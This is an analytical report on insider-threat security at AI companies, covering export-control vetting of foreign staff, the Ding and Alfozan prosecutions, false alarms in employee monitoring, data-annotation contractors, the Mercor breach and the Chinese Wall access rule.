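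This argument supports a rule about a few hostile states, not the June order, which treated Canadian and Chinese citizens alike. It is also weaker once a company limits who can reach the weights, because the company can then investigate 20 people thoroughly instead of judging thousands by their citizenship.

### The cost of excluding foreign researchers

As of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. A survey by the think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Just Security cites both figures.

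The 70 percent figure doesn't show how many people an order like the June one would exclude, because it includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad, none of whom the deemed-export rule covers. AI companies don't publish the number needed for that estimate. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team said in April 2026 that a significant number of the company's employees were not citizens and called its foreign hires a "national strategic asset".

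Excluding these people can also harm security. Rozenshtein points out that the June order could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. China also actively recruits AI researchers. A scientist barred from an American company's best models has a reason to accept an offer elsewhere, and would take years of algorithmic insights with them.

### Do contacts and conduct predict theft better?

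A review of contacts and conduct can find ties to a foreign state in citizens as well as foreign nationals. When prosecutors accused a Saudi engineer at OpenAI of planting a recording device, they alleged that he had contacts with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for the engineer's family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). If the allegations are true, those links distinguish him from other engineers who share his nationality.

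One case proves little, especially before a trial, and investigators with a warrant can learn far more than an employer. Just Security cites decades of government practice but no study comparing how well the two methods predict theft. It still makes more sense to look at contacts and conduct, because they are more closely connected to theft.

A contacts test can indirectly make nationality a factor again. If "continuing contact with nationals" of China counts against someone, nearly everyone with parents there will need a closer look. A fair reviewer would have to distinguish a weekly call to a grandmother from a paid trip arranged by a ministry. Unlike the deemed-export rule, though, the test treats a naturalised citizen and a visa holder alike if they have the same contacts.

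### What employment law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 limits how far American employers can favor their compatriots. It forbids them to treat workers worse because of national origin, in hiring or working conditions. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that preferring citizens doesn't by itself break this rule, but it does if the employer uses the preference to exclude people of a particular national origin.

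The Immigration and Nationality Act separately forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire or fire. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. It allows such discrimination where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

These laws are mostly compatible with the deemed-export rule, since most of the people they protect from citizenship discrimination are not foreign persons under that rule. A company that keeps a visa holder away from controlled files until a licence arrives is complying with the law. A company that advertises jobs for citizens only, when no law requires it, would exclude refugees and permanent residents and probably break the law. After the OpenAI arrest, some technology executives revived calls for the industry to focus on hiring US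 citizens. A company that followed those calls literally would risk breaking the law in this way.

Vetting by contacts also has a legal problem in California, where many leading AI companies have their headquarters. An employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose in writing what the inquiry covers, get the person's written permission and let them ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. A foreign agent who read one would learn what the investigators had found and missed.

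Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a few defined jobs. Either change would help against spies but make it harder for an innocent applicant to correct a mistake, such as being confused with someone of the same name. Limiting secret checks to the few people who can move weights would keep this problem small.

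### Decisions since July 2026

At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler defended the June order. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and had not needed review by other departments, S&P Global reported. He expected more rules on the release of advanced models, but added that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't cooperate voluntarily.

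A week before Lutnick's first letter, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect their most advanced technology. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, so the agencies can meet the requirement without vetting anyone. The deadline passed on October 3, and there is no public confirmation that any company has received such help.

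The memorandum assigns this work to the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and gives BIS no task, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. BIS can bar foreign employees from a model overnight, but it is not among the agencies that would help a company decide which of them to trust. Unless the two agencies coordinate, a company could vet an engineer with government help and BIS could still send a letter barring that engineer from the model.

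In November BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, restricting the computing power that data centres may provide to companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a significant departure from BIS's earlier advice that providing computing power was not an export. The rule covers chips, but it shows that BIS is willing to regulate remote access before Congress has clearly given it that power.

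The same rule formally removed the only export-control listing for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration created the listing in January 2025, and the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Without the listing, an AI company has no published threshold for when a foreign employee needs a licence to access its weights, but BIS can still impose a licence requirement by private letter.

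## Two engineers prosecuted over secrets at Google and OpenAI

American prosecutors have brought criminal cases against two engineers, one at Google and one at OpenAI, over their employers' AI secrets. The deemed-export rule would not have stopped either man because it exempts permanent residents. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, became a US permanent resident in 2021, the year before he started copying Google's files, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, has been a permanent resident since 2020, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

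A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has yet heard the evidence against him.

### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics chips (GPUs) run AI work efficiently in its data centres. The job entitled him to read confidential documents about the data centres' hardware and software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such documents to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023, using a method that helped him avoid immediate detection.

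The documents described Google's own AI chips (tensor processing units), its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They were not model weights or training data, but they would help a rival build and run the machines that train models. They are therefore closest to algorithmic insights, though written out at length.

Published counts of what he took differ. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged more than 500 files, and a year later prosecutors alleged more than 1,000. Their eventual total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages, which apparently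 covers only the documents that contained trade secrets.

Even the larger total, 14,000 pages, is tiny compared with model weights. At a generous 100 kilobytes a page, it comes to 1.4 gigabytes. Ding spread this over more than 11 months, so he would have used about an eighth of RAND's suggested quota of 1 gigabyte a month, and the limit would not have slowed him.

### Two companies in China

The first email prosecutors cite from Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young Chinese AI company, is dated June 13, 2022, about three weeks after the first upload. Rongshu's chief executive had offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent nearly five months in China from the end of October 2022 and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu.

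By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was running it as chief executive. It proposed to develop software for managing AI supercomputers. In November he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that described the team's experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company, although his employment agreement forbade outside work that competed with Google's business.

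A background check in 2019 could not have found these ties, because they didn't exist yet. A later check might have, since by April 2023 Rongshu's chief executive was introducing Ding to investors as chief technology officer. Both companies fit the description of a foreign-controlled group, but whether the Chinese state was involved in the theft is much less clear.

### What Google's controls missed

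Google had most of the controls a security consultant would recommend. It let only employees whose jobs related to the trade secrets access them. Its data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers in and out of the network, and Google also logged uploads to outside storage services. Automated tools and human analysts regularly searched badge and login records for suspicious activity. Employees received security training and signed confidentiality agreements.

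The restriction on access did not stop Ding because he was among the people allowed in, and it may have allowed in many others. At trial his lawyers argued that much of the material was open to a wide pool of Google employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury did not accept this as a defence to theft. But at a company of Google's size, an access list could be very long even if it included only people whose duties relate to the data centres.

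Google first caught Ding over a different upload. On December 2, 2023, while in China, he sent more files from Google's network to a second personal account. Google automatically limits the network access of employees who travel to China, but Ding evidently still had enough access to upload the files. When a company investigator questioned him on December 8, he said he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and did not mention the files he had taken in the previous year. Later that month he downloaded those files to his own computer.

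He booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7 and resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing in November as Zhisuan's chief executive. Google cut off his access and searched the full history of his network activity only after learning this. The search revealed the uploads of 2022 and 2023, the first of which was more than 19 months old. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before his flight.

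Google's investigators also reviewed footage from the entrance to Ding's building. On three days in December, while he was in China, another employee had scanned his badge at the entrance to make it look as if he was at work. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the helper as an intern. Google had an automatic alarm that went off if someone's badge and login appeared in different places, but investigators seem to have found the badge scans by watching the footage. Perhaps Ding didn't log in on those days.

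Google's logs contained the evidence all along, and the company used them to work out quickly what he had taken. They did not prevent the theft, because nobody had a reason to check that part of the logs until the end of 2023.

### Theft proved, espionage not

The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. American law defines economic espionage as theft that the thief intends or knows will benefit a foreign government or a body tied to one, so intending to benefit a rival company in China is not enough.

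Prosecutors had evidence linking Ding's plans to the Chinese government. He had cited its AI policies to investors and applied to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, and an internal Zhisuan memo described plans to sell to state-controlled bodies. But most of this evidence came from the autumn and winter of 2023, and the uploads he was charged over had ended that spring. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutor Casey Boome replied that a jury could reasonably conclude Ding had the plan from the start.

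The December 2023 download would have fitted the evidence better, since Ding was by then seeking the Chinese government's support, but Chhabria told prosecutors that they had not presented that download to the jury as a theft. The ruling therefore depended partly on how they had argued the case. It establishes only that they failed to prove Ding meant to help the Chinese government when he copied the files, not that he had no such intention.

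On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The sentencing guidelines suggested six months at most, and Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Together these payments equal a little over 14 months of the salary Rongshu had offered him.

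Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consisted of five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

The missing link to the state makes little practical difference to Google, because the files had left the company regardless of who was going to use them. It matters more for deterrence, because an employee who copies files first and finds a state customer later may face only theft charges. The theft counts carried up to 10 years each, compared with up to 15 for the espionage counts.

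### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff doing a security check of an executive conference room in San Francisco found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier.

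On October 9, the FBI arrested Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes the criminal complaint. Prosecutors allege that he had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there, and that security cameras had recorded him near it on several dates before the discovery. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

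Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan used AI to prepare. Between mid-August and mid-September, he reportedly asked an internal productivity tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting room sizes, calendars, and where executives and outside partners met. At the end of September, someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife asked how to build, install and hide a recorder. Prosecutors say this account shared several identifiers with his own. They have not announced any charge against his wife, according to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026).

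On October 5, after OpenAI had found the recorder, Alfozan allegedly went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder. Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'* reported that OpenAI had identified him after examining the device. The company then referred the matter to the FBI and fired him.

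OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. The company said this early on and had an interest in reassuring its customers, but no later evidence has contradicted its statement about the weights. At a hearing on November 24, prosecutor Nick Parker said that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. Parker also said that Alfozan's computer contained trade-secret material, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. An engineer may have such material for legitimate reasons, so its presence doesn't by itself prove theft.

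If the allegations are true, whoever enforced the rule about the room failed to keep Alfozan out at least twice, and he had no need to attack the servers that hold the weights. Someone who hears executives discuss a research plan learns what the company considers promising and what it has given up on. RAND's 2026 scheme for dividing up research knowledge covers how to protect such conversations.

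### No foreign sponsor shown

Nobody has shown that a foreign government or company sponsored the recording. The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. In November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government, The Times of Israel reported. They also said the investigation was continuing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

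Suspicion of Saudi involvement rests mainly on Alfozan's contacts. Prosecutors say he often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. In May the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan answered "100", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). He also allegedly asked an internal OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and HUMAIN, a Saudi state AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

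Those queries would make sense if he was collecting information for Saudi officials, or if he hoped to work for them and wanted to know what they were discussing with his employer. Engineers with his experience get job offers from many places, and accepting one is legal.

Other contacts look less sinister in context. Metz and Mekelburg reported that the Saudi military official who bought plane tickets for Alfozan's family was a naval officer who had married into the family and was the brother-in-law of Alfozan's wife. The family already had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12, three days after the arrest. Alfozan's lawyers said his wife's immigration status required her to leave by then and that he was about to start parental leave. The Saudi consulate's offer to pay all of his bail is harder to interpret. Consulates often help citizens in custody, but Judge Alex Tse said this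 offer read like "a complete blank check".

Alfozan's defence has not given its own account of the recorder. One of his lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character", and another predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would prove illusory. They stress that he has lived in the United States for 15 years and was close to becoming a citizen.

A grand jury indicted Alfozan on October 27. Tse had refused him bail eight days before the indictment but granted it on November 24, on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. In early December prosecutors asked a judge to send Alfozan back to jail because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His lawyer replied that Alfozan was obeying every condition of his release,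 according to *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (Focal News, 2026). *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as January 20, 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### How the barriers worked against each man

The two men faced different barriers, and neither had to break into a protected computer.

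| | Ding at Google (convicted of theft) | Alfozan at OpenAI (allegations) |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier he met | Monitoring of file transfers, and a ban on competing outside work | A rule that kept him out of the executive conference room |
| Barrier he did not need to cross | The access list for the trade secrets, since his job put him on it | The controls around weights, source code and customer data |
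| What caught him | An alarm about a later upload, then news of his appearance in Beijing, which led Google to search its logs | A security check of the room, then the device itself and his return to look for it |

These two prosecutions are weak evidence of how often insiders succeed, because court cases include only people who made a mistake or had bad luck. If Ding had not appeared on stage in Beijing, he might have boarded his flight before anyone searched the older logs. If someone removed a recorder the day before a security check, there would be no case to study.

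### Why monitoring flags mostly innocent people

Thieves are rare, so even an accurate monitor mostly flags honest people. Google would have had more of these false alarms if it had made its monitoring more sensitive.

A hypothetical company has 3,000 employees, three of whom are stealing secrets. Its monitoring software flags 90 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags about 30 of the 2,997 honest employees and an average of 2.7 of the three thieves, which usually means all three. Only about 8 percent of the people it flags are guilty.

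Both accuracy figures are optimistic. A thief who knows about the monitor will take files slowly or change their form, as Ding did. If the software catches only 30 percent of such people, the share of guilty people on the list falls to about 3 percent. If it also checks everybody once a month and makes new mistakes each time, it will wrongly flag about 340 of the honest employees at least once in a year. In practice it would probably flag the same few people repeatedly, such as those who work at night or travel a lot, which would put fewer people under suspicion but be worse for each of them.

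False alarms also affect how investigators treat correct ones. An investigator who has cleared eleven people in a row expects the twelfth to have an innocent explanation too. Ding said he had kept copies of his work to show what he had achieved, as many employees do. Google's alarm on December 2 was correct, but the company accepted his signature and took three more weeks to search his earlier uploads.

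A second check can help a lot if it doesn't rely on the suspect's word. Suppose the invented company searches two full years of file transfers for each person flagged, and the search confirms 90 percent of the thieves and wrongly implicates 5 percent of the innocent. The list shrinks from about 33 people to four, and about 60 percent of those left are guilty. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the same trick defeats both, the second adds little. Google had the records for such a search on December 8, and the search would have found more than 1,000 files in Ding's case.

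The other remedy is to give fewer people access. Suppose only 50 employees can reach the weights and one of them is a thief. The same software would have a 90 percent chance of catching the thief and would wrongly flag about 0.5 honest employees on average, so about 65 percent of its alarms would be correct. Investigators would also have time to look into every alarm properly. But they would be watching only people with access to the weights, so they would miss an engineer without access who planned to record a meeting.

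## Data contractors that handle training data for rival AI companies

Ding and Alfozan were employees, but much of an AI company's training data passes through people who don't work for the company directly. Outside firms recruit them, often to work from home for a few weeks at a time, and one firm may serve several competing developers at once.

*How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, counted almost 500 companies that collect and label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries. Some, such as Sama in Nairobi, employ staff in offices, while others, such as Outlier, owned by the American company Scale AI, pay independent contractors by the task. Contracts can pass through further subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, so a developer that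 wanted to vet everyone who sees its data would first have to find out who employs them.

### How people make training data

In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a former content marketer who goes by Katya describes working for Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. An AI interviewer questioned her over a webcam. To take the job she had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

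She joined several hundred people in a Slack channel who were inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each one they wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Managers referred to the company that had ordered the work only as "the client". The project stopped two days after she started. In her next job she judged real conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

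AI companies pay for those lists because computers can automatically check the work in only a few jobs. A model can learn programming by trial and error because a computer can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Developers have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who can write down what good work looks like.

### What the work gives away

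A scoring list for medical questions shows what the client counts as a good answer, and a rival that obtained it could use it to train its own model. An order for thousands of tax problems suggests that the client's model is weak at tax or that the client is planning a tax product. Scale AI's customers often gave it proprietary data and prototype products, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). People who rate a prototype's answers learn where it fails before the public sees it.

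Unlike most people who use a model's weights, annotators have to read the material they work with. An annotator working at home can photograph the screen or remember a clever task design. Five thousand tasks of 2,000 words each come to about 60 megabytes of plain text, less than a sixteenth of the monthly quota that RAND suggested for one researcher.

Hiding the client's name helps a little, because a spy who wants one company's data can't tell which project to join. But a chatbot's style, or its answers to questions about itself, may reveal who made it.

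### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta, which trains its own models, agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI. The shares carried no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta with a few other employees but stayed on Scale's board.

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and product plans. Google, Scale's largest customer, had spent about $150 million there in 2024, roughly a sixth of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. A single annotation could cost up to $100, so $200 million would have bought at least two million of them, and many outsiders would have seen some part of Google's plans. After the deal, Google set out to move all its key contracts elsewhere.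 Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back.

OpenAI left too, but its departure is weaker evidence of the deal's effect. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, quotes the company as saying that it had begun to wind down the work earlier because it needed more specialised data, though its finance chief had said days before that OpenAI would stay. Google had also been spreading its orders among more suppliers for over a year, but Reuters' sources were clear that Meta's purchase turned this into a full break. The sources described a fear of leaks but did not report an actual leak.

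Scale tried to reassure its customers. In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) wrote that Scale would give Meta no access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information. They also wrote that Scale kept each customer's data isolated, that outside security firms tested its systems, and that Wang would have no part in daily operations and would recuse himself from decisions involving a conflict of interest. The interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said Meta had no preferential access to anything, according to South China Morning Post's *Scale AI CEO stresses start-up's independence after Meta deal* (2025).

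Those measures cover files and board meetings, but they do much less to protect what Wang already knew after years of running a company that took orders from Google and OpenAI. Only a duty of confidentiality kept him from using that knowledge in his new job at a competitor. The assurance about isolated data also became less credible the same month, when Business Insider reported that Scale had kept training documents for Google, Meta and xAI, some of them marked confidential, in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, including rivals with no shares in Scale.

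About a month after the deal, Scale cut 14 percent of its workforce, according to Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs*. In 2026 it dismissed dozens more from the team that serves leading AI developers. The company survived by selling to large businesses and government agencies, and Forbes expects its revenue to pass $1 billion this year.

The threat of losing customers gives a data contractor a strong reason to maintain its information barriers. That pressure took effect quickly in this case because clients could read about Meta's stake in the news. They could not react the same way to an annotator secretly working for a foreign intelligence service, because they would not know about it.

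### The Mercor breach and an unreleased model

Metz reported that OpenAI had increasingly turned to other suppliers, including Mercor. Mercor also worked for Anthropic and Meta. In spring 2026, Mercor confirmed a security breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Hackers known as TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that thousands of companies use to connect their programs to AI services. The code collected login credentials. Someone found and removed it within hours, but it had already spread.

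An extortion gang called Lapsus$ then claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain Slack messages and videos of workers talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor has not confirmed the gang's claims, so it is uncertain how much client material got out. Meta suspended its work with the firm, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

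Mercor's monitoring of its workers may have made the breach worse. At least seven class actions followed, in which workers allege that the breach exposed screenshots of their computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Screenshots taken to check that annotators are working also show the client's task, so a firm that monitors its workers this way builds up a second copy of the data it is protecting.

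In April 2026 outsiders used information from the Mercor breach to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws and that Anthropic had kept from the public. A handful of people in a private Discord chat got in on the day Anthropic announced only a limited test release. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor.

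Both accounts are based on Bloomberg's reporting, which relied on one person familiar with the matter, supported by screenshots and a live demonstration. That person said the group had used the model regularly, though not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment. Nothing in the reports suggests that the group obtained the weights.

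The group needed both the evaluator's account, which gave it access, and Mercor's leaked information, which showed it where to use that access. An AI company that reviews each supplier separately could approve both without considering what someone could do with access or information from the two together.

### The Brewer-Nash rule

In 1989, Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* set out a formal rule for people who serve competing clients, written for market analysts at financial firms. The rule groups files by client, and clients into classes of competitors. Analysts can start with any client, but once they open one client's file, the computer blocks access to the files of that client's competitors and no others.

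Under the reading rule, a person may open file r only if every file c they have already opened concerns either the same client, Y(c) = Y(r), or a client in a different class, X(c) ≠ X(r). Here Y(f) is the client that file f concerns, and X(f) is that client's class.

The rule for writing is stricter. A person may write to a client's file only if the reading rule lets them open it and they cannot read confidential files from any other client. Otherwise, one client's secrets could reach a rival through a third client's files. Suppose a data firm serves two rival AI companies, A and B, and a hospital. Maria works on A and the hospital, while Tom works on B and the hospital, and neither ever opens a rival's file. If Maria pastes A's scoring list into a hospital file, Tom can still read it there and use it for B.

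Maria's requests would go like this:

| What Maria asks to do | What she has opened so far | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open A's scoring list | Nothing | Yes | The first choice is free |
| Write an ideal answer for A | A | Yes | She can read no other client's secrets |
| Open B's or C's tasks | A | No | They compete with A |
| Open the hospital's records | A | Yes | The hospital competes with none of them |
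| Write another answer for A | A and the hospital | No | She could copy hospital data into A's files |

The last row shows that the rule suits annotators badly, because their job is writing. Once Maria opens the hospital's records, she can't write for any client. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that the original rule allows very little writing and proposed changing the classes as people work, which adds more walls instead. A data firm that kept the 1989 version would in practice give each annotator only one client.

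Following the rule takes a lot of people. Brewer and Nash proved that a firm needs at least as many people as there are clients in its largest class, so a firm serving three AI companies needs at least three annotators. It usually needs more. If A, B and C each want 100 doctors for a month, one company after another, the same 100 doctors could do all three projects without the rule, but the firm needs 300 with it. The rule also never expires, so Katya's two days on a cancelled project would have permanently barred her from working for that client's rivals.

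Files that nobody can trace to a client are exempt, so anyone may read them. Brewer and Nash assumed that a firm could disguise data well enough, but noted that this requires enough data to keep people from working out its source. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so an annotator has a fair chance of guessing which one a file came from.

The rule would still be useful to Mercor, which plans to open an office in Asia next year and wants Chinese AI developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. If Mercor put those developers in the same class as OpenAI and Anthropic, nobody could write tasks for an American company and later use the files on Mercor's system to reuse them for a Chinese one. But the system tracks only what a person has opened on it, so an annotator who signs up with two data firms can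 work for one developer at the first and its rival at the second without either firm's records showing a conflict.

### A thief who wants only one client

Suppose Maria took the job to steal from A. She asks for A's project on her first day, and the rule lets her have it because it allows any first choice. It also allows every later request for A's files because she has already chosen A. She could therefore open everything the firm holds for A, although the rule would keep her from B's data.

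Brewer and Nash designed their model to stop an honest or half-honest analyst from using one client's secrets to advise another. That harm requires two clients, while espionage requires only one, so preventing espionage was outside the model's purpose. Military rules instead give each person a need-to-know list in advance. Brewer and Nash pointed out that such a list doesn't record what someone has already read, so a manager who reassigns a worker can't tell whether the change creates a conflict.

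A data firm can both limit the tasks each worker sees and track which clients they have worked for. Maria's manager would assign her 20 of company A's tasks and nothing else, though she could still steal those 20. The firm's software would also record that she has worked for A, so that it could block her from the data of A's rivals.

### Workers under false names

A firm that hires people it never meets may not know who is doing the work. North Korea has placed many technology workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or borrowed identities, mainly to earn money for its government. Helpers in the United States keep the employers' laptops running at home so that the worker appears to be connecting from an American address. US courts have convicted some of these helpers. In June 2025, the US Justice Department said that workers in one such scheme had also obtained export-controlled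 data from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

Data work would suit such a person because the contracts are short and nobody expects to see the worker in an office. Katya's second offer called for an introductory video meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract, which leaves little time to check anything.

The usual checks each test something different:

- A background check tests the name on the application. If the name belongs to a real person with a clean record, the impostor passes.
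- A live video interview, compared with an identity document, can expose a stranger who is using someone else's passport. It fails if the passport's owner sits the interview and then hands over the account.
- Repeated face checks during the work can catch that handover, at the price of more surveillance and more stored images.
- Checks on where a connection comes from stop careless impostors, but a laptop in a helper's house defeats them.
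- Meeting in person, or collecting a company laptop in person, is much harder to fake. It also removes much of the speed for which clients hire these firms.

A security failure at one firm can weaken identity checks at others. The data stolen from Mercor appears to include identity documents and recordings of workers' faces and voices, according to Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, said the breach gave criminals what they needed to impersonate countless people. He has a product to sell, but his concern is reasonable because people can't replace their faces the way they can replace a passport.

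None of these checks would stop a real expert who applies under their own name and takes instructions from a foreign state. To guard against such a person, the firm has to limit what any one worker can see.

### Splitting, disguising and confining the data

Tasks are the easiest part of a project to divide among staff. If a client orders 6,000 tasks and 300 annotators write 20 each, an annotator who steals their own share gets a third of one percent of the order. But a reviewer who checks ten people's work sees 200 tasks, and a project manager may see all 6,000, so the firm should focus its vetting on reviewers and managers. The instructions are harder to divide, since all 300 annotators need them to write to the same standard, and they may be worth more to a rival than any batch of tasks. The client can withhold from the contractor its record of which tasks it used and how much they improved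 the model.

Replacing names with codes protects the users whose conversations annotators read and can hide the client, but it doesn't hide the design of the task, which is what a rival would copy. It can also remove details that annotators need. A doctor can't judge an answer about a drug dose without the patient's age and the name of the drug.

The firm can also keep the data on its own machines and send annotators only a picture of the screen, with copying and downloading switched off. This stops an ordinary worker from stealing data in bulk, but not from photographing the screen with a phone. Requiring annotators to work in a supervised room without phones would prevent that, but the firm would lose the specialists who do this work from home in the evening. Confidential computing keeps data inside a protected part of the chip while a program uses it. Experts whom Gekker and colleagues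 consulted ranked it fourth in importance among AI security measures. It can stop a cloud company's administrators from reading training data, but it can't stop the annotators.

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Reuters in 2025 that many AI companies wanted to employ annotators directly to keep their data secure. Mercor sells technology for recruiting annotators, so Foody had an interest in saying so. Direct employment avoids sharing a supplier with rivals, but the company then has to vet and supervise a large temporary workforce itself. It would make sense to use direct employees first for work on prototypes and tests of dangerous abilities, and to leave routine ratings of tone and grammar to people working from home.

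Tighter secrecy also makes it harder for workers to report abuses. In February 2026 a Swedish newspaper revealed that Meta's smart glasses had captured intimate recordings. A Kenyan worker told Arends that managers at Sama, which supplied workers to train Meta's AI, then tried to find out who had talked and threatened to "deal with" them. Meta ended its work with Sama in Nairobi, and more than 1,000 people lost their jobs.

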